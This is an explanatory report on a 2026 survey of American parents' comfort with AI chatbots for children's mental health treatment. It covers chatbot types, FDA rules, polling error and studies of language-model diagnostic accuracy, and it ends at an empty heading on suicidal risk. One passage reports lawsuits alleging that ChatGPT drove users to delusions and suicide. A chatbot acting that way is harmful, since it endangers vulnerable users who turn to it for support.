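# Parents' views of mental health chatbots for children: the Harvard and Boston Children's survey of 2026

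## The survey and the kinds of chatbot it concerns

In a national survey of American parents, 76 percent were less than comfortable with the idea of AI-powered mental health treatment for their children. Researchers from Harvard Medical School, Boston Children's Hospital and RAND, a public policy research organization, ran the survey in November 2025, and the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results a year later. The first author is Rosemary Martoma, a Harvard Medical School instructor in pediatrics at Boston Children's.

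The researchers asked 572 parents with at least one child aged 5 to 17 to rate their comfort on a four-point scale. According to Powell (2026), in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, an article in the university's Harvard Gazette, the 76 percent answered either "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable", and about 24 percent answered "somewhat comfortable" or "very comfortable". The headline figure therefore combines parents who reject the idea outright with parents who only lean against it, and with 572 respondents it has a sampling error of a few percentage points either way. It also covers a wide range of ages, and treatment by chatbot would be very different for a five-year-old, who may not be able to read the replies, than for a 17-year-old who already uses chatbots for schoolwork.

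Parents cared most about the accuracy of the diagnosis in such treatment, the level of empathy the chatbot expresses, a recommendation from a medical professional, and a guarantee of confidentiality and privacy. They cared less about cost, flexible scheduling and the wait for an appointment. Neither list is necessarily in order of importance, but diagnostic accuracy probably belongs at or near the top, since Martoma singled it out when speaking to Powell.

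The lower group is more surprising, because cost, scheduling and waiting are software's clearest advantages over a clinic. A chatbot can reply at midnight for little or no money, and people usually argue for using one by pointing to the shortage of therapists. Parents may still care about the factors low on the list. A parent can mind a long wait a great deal and still refuse to shorten it with a tool that might misdiagnose the child.

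### Three kinds of chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) dates the first one, Eliza, to 1964. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the American Psychological Association, prepared that overview for advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Today's chatbots usually run on a large language model, a statistical model that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. OpenAI launched the best known chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022, and by the spring of 2025 about a third of American adults had tried it.

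ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, meant for any task a user might type in, and people also ask it what to do when they feel miserable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, reviewed the field in November 2026. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports experts' warnings that general-purpose chatbots are not designed for mental health needs and can be dangerous when people use them for that purpose.

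A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and its main purpose is the relationship with the user. Character.AI, where users talk with invented personalities, is the usual example. In *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the Jed Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with young people's mental health, describes this kind of AI as acting like a person with whom the user can build a relationship.

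A therapy chatbot is designed to deliver psychological treatment. The current example is Therabot, developed by Nicholas Jacobson's lab at Dartmouth. *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (Geisel News, 2026), published by Dartmouth's medical school, credits Jacobson with leading the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI, which composes new text. *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (VTDigger, 2026) likewise describes Therabot as the first generative AI mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial.

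Many apps fall between the general-purpose products and Therabot because developers made them for mental health but they don't offer treatment. GAO classes all such software as "purpose-built" and gives modest examples, such as breathing exercises, lessons on mental health topics and support between visits to a counselor. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) also contrasts the technology of two apps: Woebot, which reportedly followed fixed rules, and Sonia, which uses generative AI. Experts can check a rule-based program's replies before anyone sees them, but they can't check everything a generative program might produce.

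These kinds reflect what a chatbot's maker intended, but people can use it for other purposes. A teenager can ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and, in the next message, for help with panic attacks. If the teenager asks it to talk like a close friend or a therapist, it will usually do so. Teenagers also use companion chatbots for different purposes. In survey figures that Wright cites from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, entertainment is teenagers' most common reason for using AI companions, at 30 percent, but 18 percent use them for advice and 12 percent to share things they would not tell friends or family.

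Marketing makes the kinds of chatbot even harder to tell apart. The American Psychological Association warns that some products claim to offer "therapy", or even to hold a license, without clinical validation. Experts also disagree on where to draw the boundaries. The association's advisory groups Character.AI and ChatGPT together because neither claims to address mental health and people use both for company. The difference between them still seems worth keeping for parents, since a product whose whole purpose is a relationship raises sharper questions about attachment than a homework tool does.

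The distinction between kinds of chatbot matters mostly because evidence about one kind does not apply to another. The advisory cites preliminary studies in which purpose-built mental health software was associated with lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, but none of those studies covered general-purpose chatbots. Parents can therefore infer very little about ChatGPT from a good trial of Therabot, or about Therabot from a frightening story about Character.AI.

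### Advice, wellness and treatment

A second distinction, which applies across the kinds of chatbot, is between emotional advice, wellness products and medical treatment. If a 15-year-old who lies awake worrying about school asks ChatGPT how to calm down, the answer is emotional advice, of the sort a friend or an aunt might give. An app of breathing exercises that a company sells for managing stress is a wellness product. Software that a company offers to treat the teenager's anxiety disorder is medical treatment, though all three might show the same breathing exercise.

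Emotional advice is the loosest of these, because it requires no diagnosis and no one takes responsibility for a course of care. The American Psychological Association describes emotional support as including other perspectives on a problem, advice about relationships, and suggestions for improving one's mood. It counts such support among the most common uses of generative AI chatbots in 2025.

American law distinguishes a wellness product from a treatment by its intended purpose. Medical devices include software and other products that their makers intend for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing a disease. How a particular child uses a product is not part of this definition. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the test is the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling.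 The agency can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design, or how the company distributes it.

Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to a disease, falls outside the definition of a device. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets this exception. A general wellness product must have only wellness uses and pose a low risk to users and other people. Its maker may claim that it promotes relaxation or helps manage stress, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder would disqualify it as a wellness product.

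One of the agency's examples of an acceptable product is software that records a person's sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". A wellness app can therefore mention anxiety by name, but it cannot offer to treat it.

Parents can infer little about an app's quality from its classification as a wellness product. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices, and it states that being in the category does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The "wellness" label describes what the maker claims, so excellent and useless apps can both carry it if they are low-risk and their makers do not claim too much.

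Some software may meet the definition of a medical device, but the FDA does not currently enforce its device rules against it because the risk is low. One example is a program that helps patients with a psychiatric diagnosis keep up their coping skills by giving them a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

The agency divides digital mental health devices into therapeutics, which help treat a psychiatric condition, and diagnostics, which help assess or monitor a patient. Most of the devices it has authorized require a prescription, which provides some clinician oversight because a licensed professional prescribes the software, reviews its work or can intervene. For instance, a diagnostic aid for autism in children analyzes patient data and gives the clinician a statistical estimate of whether the child may have the condition.

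None of these authorized products is an AI chatbot. By November 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Wright expected the first clearances of AI chatbots "soon". A year later GAO found that there were still none, although two companies had advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review. The rules are also unsettled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market.

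### What parents judged and what young people use

The researchers asked parents about the treatment end of this range. Powell describes the subject both as AI-powered treatment and as AI-led therapy, meaning that software conducts the sessions in place of a clinician. In November 2025, no FDA-authorized chatbot of this kind was available for children in the United States. Most respondents must have been judging an idea, and they may have pictured different things, from a hospital's own program to ChatGPT with a kind tone. The FDA notes that the mix of medical devices and wellness apps confuses users, who may not know which is which.

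The parents' first concern, accurate diagnosis, fits the treatment reading well because it is something to ask of a medical product. A wellness app may not claim to diagnose, and OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool, although its reply to a teenager who describes a month of low mood may well mention depression.

Young people mostly use AI in ways closer to the advice end. The best recent figures are in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, also from November 2025. Of these, 19.2 percent had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. RAND's researchers estimate that this amounts to about 8.2 million young people. Nearly the same share, 19.8 percent, had received counseling from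 a mental health professional.

The products RAND names are ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI. Character.AI is a companion chatbot, the other three are general-purpose, and none is a therapy chatbot. General-purpose products very likely account for most of the use, because they are widespread and few real therapy chatbots exist. The survey cannot give the exact share because, as Daily Briefing's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out, its questions did not separate chatbots designed for therapy from those with many uses.

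The 76 percent therefore doesn't measure how many parents object to a daughter asking ChatGPT how to make up with a friend. Some surely do, but others might accept that and still refuse to let software treat her depression. In the parents' survey, everyday use of chatbots in the family was not associated with greater comfort. The age ranges of the two surveys also overlap only from 12 to 17, and in RAND's sample that group was less likely than 18- to 21-year-olds to ask chatbots for mental health advice.

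## What parental comfort measures and how firm the 76 percent is

The survey measured how comfortable parents felt with an idea on the day a researcher asked them. The 76 percent therefore doesn't show how many parents distrust chatbots or would forbid them, or how many have children who will never use one.

### Comfort, trust, permission and behavior

Trust is a parent's expectation that a chatbot will give sound advice. Permission is a decision about whether the child may use it, and behavior is what the family does. Comfort probably correlates with all three, but only loosely. A parent can believe that a chatbot is accurate and still dislike the idea of a child confiding in a machine, and a teenager with a phone can use one regardless of what the parent has decided.

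Suppose a mother's son has been on a therapist's waiting list for months. She is uneasy about chatbots and would answer "not too comfortable", but she would let him use one until the appointment because she thinks it is better than nothing. The researchers would count her among the 76 percent, even though her unease is a poor guide to what she will do.

A father might accept a chatbot only under clinician oversight, for instance if his daughter's psychologist prescribed it and read the conversations. He would answer "not comfortable at all" if he pictured an app that his daughter downloads by herself, but might answer "somewhat comfortable" if he pictured a hospital program. The same view could therefore put him on either side of the headline figure. Parents in the survey put a professional's recommendation among the things they cared about most, so many probably share his view, but a single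 question about comfort can't show how many.

Both cases suggest that the 76 percent overstates outright refusal. The 24 percent may also overstate acceptance, because parents whose child isn't ill can say they are somewhat comfortable with treatment without having to act on it. Comfort and use also differ when adults answer about their own care. *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of American adults by the survey company YouGov, found that 23 percent were comfortable with the idea of an AI therapist, while 6 percent had used AI for therapy and another 17 percent would consider it. Many of those who were comfortable presumably didn't need therapy, so the gap doesn't mean they would refuse it if they did.

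Parents can also rely on AI more than their attitudes toward it suggest. *AI and Parenting* (Lurie Children's, 2026) reported that 31 percent of parents had followed AI advice over their own parental instincts, and about a quarter of those had done so for emotional guidance. Many parents in the same hospital survey were cautious about AI.

### The margin of error

A sample of 572 parents will differ somewhat from all American parents by luck alone. The usual measure of that luck is the 95 percent margin of error. If researchers drew many random samples and put the margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the simple formula is

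margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.76 and *n* at 572, the standard error is about 0.018 and the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the simple range is roughly 72.5 to 79.5 percent.

This formula assumes that every answer counts equally. Pollsters usually weight their samples, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, income and education. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, as if the sample were smaller. If weighting hypothetically doubled the variance, the 572 parents would give an estimate only as precise as one from 286 equally weighted parents, and the margin would grow by a factor of √2 to about 5 points.

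That illustration is reasonable, though slightly pessimistic compared with two similar polls. For a share of 50 percent, YouGov's poll of 1,082 respondents would have a simple margin of error of 3.0 points. The company reports 3.9 points after adjusting for weights, which implies a variance about 1.7 times the simple one. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a study of 1,458 parents and their teenagers, reports a margin of 3.3 points where the simple formula gives 2.6, which also implies a factor of about 1.7. With the same factor, the 76 percent figure from the 572 parents would have a margin of about 4.6 points.

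None of this undermines the main finding. With the 5-point margin of error, the range is 71 to 81 percent, so sampling error could not plausibly account for the majority. But a difference between 76 percent here and 72 or 80 percent in another poll is too small to interpret.

Findings about the comfortable parents are much less firm, since 24 percent of 572 is only about 137 people. If half of them said they had used a chatbot themselves (an invented example), the simple margin of error would be about 8 points, or about 12 if weighting doubled the variance. With the 12-point margin, the result would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 38 to 62 percent.

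The margin also covers only the error that comes from random sampling. For its study of parents and teenagers, Pew used a panel that the research company Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, which is about as careful as American polling gets. The cumulative response rate was still only 1.2 percent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for the age or income of the people who are missing, but not for an attitude to technology that nobody measured. Pew also warns that question wording can introduce error or bias. That matters a good deal here, because a scale with two comfortable and two uncomfortable answers has no middle option, so a parent with no real opinion has to choose a side.

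### What went with comfort

Powell reports that parents who were at least somewhat comfortable with AI-powered treatment for a child were also comfortable with AI-led therapy for themselves, and expected AI to perform about as well as human professionals or better. Parents whose child had received behavioral therapy in the past year were more comfortable with AI treatment for a child. Everyday chatbot use, by the parent or the child, was not linked to greater comfort.

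The parents gave all these answers in one survey, so the answers don't show which attitude came first or whether something else produced them all. The findings therefore don't establish that parents accept a chatbot for their child because they have considered using one themselves and decided that the software is good enough.

Parents may well be comfortable with AI-led therapy for a child because they would accept it for themselves. But a general liking for new technology, or a low opinion of therapists, would raise comfort with both. People also tend to answer similar questions consistently, and if that explains the link between the two answers, it is little more than the same opinion recorded twice.

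Expectations about performance are harder to interpret, and it matters more whether they lead to comfort or result from it. A convincing trial could change many minds if parents become comfortable because they expect AI to perform well, but it might change very few if they expect this because they already like the idea. A parent who has met several poor clinicians might also agree that AI would do as well without thinking highly of AI.

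Adults in general have low expectations of AI as a therapist. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 55 percent thought AI worse than professionals at conducting therapy, while 24 percent thought it equal or better. That 24 percent is close to the 23 percent who were comfortable with an AI therapist, though they may not be the same people. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll, 41 percent thought AI at least equal to professionals at diagnosing medical conditions, but only 25 percent thought so of therapy. A parent's general expectation of "AI performance" may therefore combine a fairly favorable view of diagnosis with a poor view of therapy.

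The link with a child's recent therapy has several plausible explanations. These parents know what the sessions involve and may see parts that software could do, such as practicing a coping skill between visits. They may have struggled to get the therapy they have. Some may picture a chatbot supervised by their child's own therapist, which is easier to accept. Or they may be more open than other parents to mental health treatment of any kind, which would also explain why their child was in therapy.

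A similar pattern appears among young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), which covers RAND's youth survey, reports that those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had about 1.9 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for other characteristics. The 95 percent range is 1.2 to 3.0, so the link is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The result fits the idea that contact with care and openness to chatbots go together, perhaps because both follow from need, but it doesn't show that seeing a physician leads anyone to use a chatbot.

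Parents' comfort was not linked to their everyday chatbot use. This is the most interesting of these results, because technology companies might hope that familiarity will reduce resistance. The most likely explanation is that parents see therapy as separate from homework and recipes. The effects of experience could also cancel out, if some users are impressed by a chatbot's fluency and others have caught it making confident mistakes.

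The survey could also have missed a modest link between chatbot use and comfort. Suppose half of the 572 parents used chatbots. The margin of error on the difference in comfort between users and non-users would be about 7 points under simple random sampling, or 10 if weighting doubled the variance. If users were 5 points more comfortable than non-users, a survey of this size would often fail to detect it. The result does make a large effect of familiarity unlikely.

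An experiment could separate these explanations better than more questions of the same kind. Researchers could randomly assign parents to read different descriptions of the same chatbot, for example with and without a pediatrician's recommendation, and compare their answers. A difference too large to be chance would come from the description.

### How other polls compare

The closest comparison is a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 1,458 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, conducted in September and October 2025. It asked whether they would "be okay with" their teen using chatbots for various purposes. This wording is closer to permission than to comfort, though *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the answers as comfort. Emotional support or advice was the only purpose that a majority rejected.

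Later polls were of adults in general. In April 2026, YouGov asked respondents about getting therapy themselves through a smartphone app "rather than having an in-person visit". In May, the survey firm Verasight asked how people regarded others who use AI as a therapist or mentor (*A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively*, 2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam reported a Pew poll from June on whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who seek support from them (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026).

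| Poll and fieldwork | Respondents | Subject | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 1,458 parents of teens | Teen getting emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% |
| Harvard survey, in Powell, Nov. 2025 | 572 parents of children aged 5 to 17 | AI-powered treatment for one's child | 24% | 76% | – |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,082 adult citizens | AI therapist for oneself | 23% | 66% | 11% |
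| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 adults | People who use AI as a therapist or mentor | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Effect on people seeking support for depression | 17% | 36% | 47% |

A further 4 percent of Pew's parents had not heard of chatbots.

The unfavorable shares run from 35 to 76 percent, but much of that spread reflects how many people gave an undecided answer where one was offered, as the last column shows. More than half did so in Verasight's poll. Among those who took a side, the favorable share was 24 percent in Pew's poll of parents, 26 percent in YouGov's and 22 percent in Verasight's, all close to the 24 percent in the Harvard survey. It was 32 percent in the June poll about depression. This comparison assumes that undecided people would divide as the others did, which may be wrong, and the questions differ in almost every other respect.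 Still, the similar results make it unlikely that the 76 percent is a quirk of one sample, though it probably includes some parents who would have answered "not sure" if they could.

In YouGov's results, about three in four of the adults who were uncomfortable with an AI therapist chose "very uncomfortable". If parents divided the same way, firm opponents would make up somewhat more than half of all parents, and those who were only somewhat uneasy, like the mother with a son on the waiting list, would make up about one in five. This is a guess, since the YouGov adults were judging their own care rather than a child's.

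The parents Pew surveyed were no more lenient than those in the Harvard survey, and a majority objected to chatbots giving emotional support, although that is milder than treatment. Perhaps many parents don't separate advice from treatment as neatly as regulators do. The two groups may also have had different products in mind, since Pew named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai earlier in its questionnaire, while "AI-powered treatment" could suggest something more medical and better supervised.

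Pew's survey supports the idea that parents treat emotional matters separately from other uses. In it, 79 percent were fine with their teen using a chatbot to search for information and 58 percent with using one for help on schoolwork, but only 28 percent with casual conversation. Adults in the June poll likewise viewed chatbots more negatively as support for depression than for stress. For stress, 29 percent thought chatbots did more to hurt and 22 percent more to help.

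Polls of all adults may exaggerate parents' reluctance. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 30 percent of parents with children under 18 thought it was a good idea for parents to let children use AI tools, and 42 percent thought it was a bad idea. Among other adults, the figures were 13 and 58 percent. Parents were also more likely to have a great deal of trust in AI to provide accurate information (21 percent against 8 percent). Children's use was favored by 37 percent of fathers and 24 percent of mothers, so the mix of mothers and fathers in a sample could shift its result by a few points.

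Three in ten lower-income parents told Pew that they would be okay with their teen using a chatbot for emotional support, a larger share than among middle- and upper-income parents, although higher-income parents were more open to chatbots for finding information. Lower-income parents are probably more accepting of emotional support from chatbots because families who can't easily pay for a therapist are more willing to consider a substitute. Cost ranked low among parents' concerns in the Harvard survey, which is some evidence against this explanation, but an average over all parents can hide a minority for whom cost is decisive. Income also overlaps with race, and McClain and colleagues found Black parents more accepting of chatbots for emotional support than Hispanic or White parents, so income may not be the whole cause.

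YouGov's April poll of adults doesn't support the idea that lower income makes people keener on AI therapy in general. When asked about their own therapy, 22 percent of those with family incomes under $50,000 were comfortable with an AI therapist, compared with 30 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The groups had 417 and 241 people, so sampling error could account for the whole difference.

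Opinion also differs between chatbot users and the general public. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information finds them helpful. Yet 49 percent of adults under 30 think chatbots hurt lonely people more than they help them. That is the highest share of any age group, even though adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. People can evidently find a tool useful for themselves and still worry about its effect on others, and a parent who uses ChatGPT every day may think the same way about a child.

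### The year between the questions and the results

The parents' answers were a year old when they were published, which is a long time for this subject. In the year before the fieldwork, the share of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose by almost half, according to figures reported in AJMC (2026).

YouGov's polls offer the best evidence on whether attitudes moved as quickly, because the company asked nearly the same question about AI therapists in August 2025 and April 2026, before and after the Harvard fieldwork. The share who were comfortable rose from 21 to 23 percent, which is well within the margin of error. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 23 to 37 percent, a change too large to attribute easily to sampling. Few adults that young have school-age children now, though many will in later years.

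Over a similar period, the share of adults who were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse rose from 35 percent in June 2025 to 43 percent in spring 2026. Comfort did not fall as concern rose, so neither works as a measure of the other.

Parents' views may have shifted in either direction since the fieldwork. Parents answered in a month when OpenAI faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to delusions and suicide (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025), and such news may have temporarily lowered their comfort. Another year of everyday use could have made chatbots seem more ordinary or given parents more reasons to worry. Comfort's links with a child's therapy and with expectations of AI may also have changed as more families gained experience of their own. Researchers would have to ask a new sample of parents the same question to find out.

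## Diagnostic accuracy and the recognition of danger

Parents in the Harvard survey cared a great deal about accurate diagnosis, which matters because a child with the wrong diagnosis is likely to get the wrong treatment. A chatbot that talks to a troubled child also has to notice when the child is in danger. This is a different skill, and a chatbot may be good at one but not the other.

### How a clinician diagnoses a child

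Clinicians have to diagnose depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from what several people report, because no blood test detects either condition. *Comprehensive Psychiatric Evaluation* (2017), a guide for families from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, describes an evaluation that usually lasts a few hours and may need more than one visit. The psychiatrist interviews the child and the parents, and asks about the child's development, health, friends and schooling, and about illness in the family. With the parents' permission, the psychiatrist may also contact the school or the family doctor.

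Some assessments are more extensive. For the study *The faster internal clock in ADHD is related to lower processing speed*, clinicians held at least four sessions per child. They interviewed the child and a parent, gave an intelligence test, did physical and neurological examinations, and read school reports. Parents filled in questionnaires rating the child's symptoms, and teachers did the same if the parents agreed. A team that included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers then evaluated the results.

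Clinicians want several accounts because each can mislead. A teacher may see restlessness that never appears at home, and a teenager may hide sadness from her parents but admit it to a psychiatrist. Young children are poor at reporting their own symptoms. *Childhood maltreatment and the structural development of hippocampus across childhood and adolescence* used only parents' reports at its first assessment because self-reports from children under 11 were considered relatively unreliable. Some parents in the Harvard survey had children as young as five, and a chatbot that talked only to a child of that age would get very little reliable information.

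Rating scales are quick, but *ADHD*, a review of the condition and its treatment, advises against diagnosing from them alone. Rigid cut-offs can produce many false positives and false negatives, according to *Family and developmental history of female versus male adolescents with ADHD*. The clinician also has to rule out other causes, because a child who can't concentrate may be anxious, short of sleep or physically ill. *Evaluating attention deficit and hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* recommends a thorough medical evaluation for this reason, and adds that ADHD is hard to diagnose in preschool children because most of them are easily distracted.

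A text chatbot can do a fair amount of diagnostic work. It can ask the child and a parent the interview questions separately, give and score a rating scale, and summarize an uploaded school report. But it can't examine the child or take blood, and it can't see that a girl who types "I'm fine" has been crying. It also can't easily check who is typing. Clinic staff could fill most of these gaps by collecting the missing information, but a teenager alone with ChatGPT supplies only her own account. In November 2025, advisers to the FDA concluded that current AI could not, by itself, reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity or detect suicidal risk.

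### How often a positive result is right

Researchers usually describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly flags, and its specificity, the share of well people it correctly clears. After a positive result, a parent wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both figures and on how common the illness is among the people who take the test.

Suppose that 2,000 adolescents take a test for depression and that 15 percent of them, or 300, are depressed, which is close to the latest national figure. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, reports that 15.1 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the year before its 2025 survey. If the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85 percent, it correctly flags 255 of the 300 and misses 45. It also wrongly flags 15 percent of the 1,700 who are not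 depressed, or another 255, so half of the 510 adolescents it flags don't have depression.

For a share *p* of ill people, the general formula is

chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here the true alarms contribute 0.85 × 0.15 and the false ones 0.15 × 0.85, so the answer is exactly one half.

A negative result is much more reliable. Of the 1,490 adolescents the test clears, 1,445 (97 percent) are well. The other 45 may be worse off than if they had never taken the test, because their parents may stop looking for help.

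The example also shows why a single accuracy score can mislead. The test is right for 1,700 of the 2,000 adolescents, or 85 percent. A program that told everyone they were well would also be right for 1,700, but it would miss every case of depression.

The 15 percent figure covers a whole year. According to SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025), the survey counts adolescents who reported at least two weeks of depressed mood or lost interest, together with problems such as poor sleep or low energy. Fewer are depressed at any one time. In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies that used diagnostic interviews and found rates from 3 to 11 percent. Teenagers who ask a chatbot about their low mood, however, are probably more likely than average to be depressed.

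The 40 percent in the table's third row is a guess at the rate among teenagers who seek help. The last row uses the PHQ-A, a common depression questionnaire for adolescents. *Whom to screen for anxiety and depression* (2022) reports that it has a sensitivity of 73 percent and a specificity of 94 percent.

| Share depressed, of 2,000 adolescents | Test (sensitivity / specificity) | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Chance a positive is right |
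|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% / 85% | 255 | 255 | 45 | 50% |
| 3% | 85% / 85% | 51 | 291 | 9 | 15% |
| 40% | 85% / 85% | 680 | 180 | 120 | 79% |
| 15% | PHQ-A (73% / 94%) | 219 | 102 | 81 | 68% |

An imaginary test at 85 percent is fairly good by the standards of existing questionnaires. In the seven studies that Viswanathan and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity ranged from 59 to 94 percent and specificity from 38 to 96 percent. These questionnaires are still useful because a clinician examines the adolescents who score high and can set aside the false alarms. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors, recommends screening for depression at ages 12 to 18, but *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2024) notes that the task force found too little evidence to judge screening in younger children. A chatbot working alone has no clinician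 to check its results unless it persuades the family to see one.

### How language models score on diagnosis

Language models diagnose best from clearly written case descriptions. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review from May 2026, covers seven studies that used such descriptions, called vignettes. The models generally performed well, and in some comparisons they equaled or beat mental health professionals. In one of the strongest results, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for clinical psychologists and 49.5 percent for primary care physicians. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*.

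Exam questions are further from practice. In *Performance of large language models ChatGPT and Gemini*, Neubauer, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 150 multiple-choice questions about child and adolescent psychiatry. Such questions test knowledge of the field, but a model that can state the criteria for ADHD may still be unable to determine whether a particular child meets them.

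The difficulty grows when a case is ambiguous. *MentalBench* (2026) tested models at different levels of ambiguity, using criteria for 23 disorders that psychiatrists encoded from the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual. The best models did well on clear questions, but when disorders shared symptoms, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. That is a serious weakness in a tool for families, who have little else to help them judge when to doubt an answer.

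The best direct comparison with clinicians is *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (July 2026). Ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms and signs in each. An expert panel set the correct ratings, and 108 early-career clinicians did the same task from video recordings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models, at 72 percent, which placed them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. In the depression interview, GPT-5.1 scored 81 percent and the average clinician scored 79 percent.

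This is good evidence that a recent model can interpret an interview about as well as a junior clinician, especially since the models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the patient. But the models didn't conduct the interviews themselves, and three cases of depression, mania and schizophrenia are little evidence of how a model would handle a restless seven-year-old. The researchers also gave the models definitions of the symptoms and combined three attempts at each answer, which is more help than a family would normally give ChatGPT.

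Models have done less well with patients' own accounts. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested several on psychiatric screening from patient narratives, and accuracy ranged from 49 to 86 percent depending on the model and the disorder. On a stricter measure, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers however rare the illness is, they scored only 0.16 to 0.38. The models also tended to discount symptoms when the narrative mentioned protective factors, which might include a supportive family. This could be a problem with teenagers, who may well mention good friends and grades even when they are depressed.

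Sun and colleagues provide the most relevant figures on children because they used real patients' records. They removed the admission diagnosis from the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients at six centers in China, gave the notes to three models, and compared each model's answer with the diagnosis at discharge. Of the patients, 1,881 were 17 or younger. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly for 61.0 percent of these young patients, compared with 71.7 percent of all patients and 78.9 percent of those aged 60 or over. It was partly right for another 19.5 percent of the young patients and wrong for the rest.

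GPT-4 was least accurate on behavioral and emotional disorders that begin in childhood, such as ADHD, getting 44.9 percent exactly right. It identified all eight patients in the group that includes autism, but the reported precision implies that it also wrongly put about 18 others there, most of whom had a behavioral disorder. Sun and colleagues suggest that younger patients are harder to diagnose because their symptoms vary and fluctuate more, while older patients have longer histories and fuller notes.

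These scores are hard to judge because the researchers did not ask clinicians to diagnose from the same notes. Psychiatrists often disagree about children's diagnoses too, and 61 percent might be close to what a junior doctor would manage. The notes probably raised the models' scores, because a psychiatrist had already interviewed each patient and chosen what to write down, and some notes named drugs, such as lithium, that hint at the diagnosis. On the other hand, the researchers used one plain instruction, and accuracy rose by two or three points in a small pilot when they asked a model to reason step by step.

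Newer models probably do better, though the evidence is thinner for children than for adults. In the same records, GPT-4 scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-3.5 across all patients but only 1.7 points higher among young patients, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better on childhood behavioral disorders. Sun and colleagues ran their tests in January 2025, when GPT-4 was already nearly two years old. Families now use much stronger models, which would very likely score higher on the same notes. The improvement may be smaller for a child who is typing alone, because better reasoning can't replace missing information, such as a teacher's report that nobody has requested.

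Parents who doubt that AI can interpret a well-prepared case as accurately as a clinician are probably too pessimistic, at least about adult depression. Their caution is more justified when the software must also gather the evidence, as it often would in AI-led therapy. No model in these studies interviewed a child. The results are more encouraging for tools that clinicians use. In the July 2026 comparison, researchers simulated disagreements between pairs of clinicians and found that letting a model settle them was more accurate than picking one of the two clinicians at random.

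### Recognizing suicidal risk

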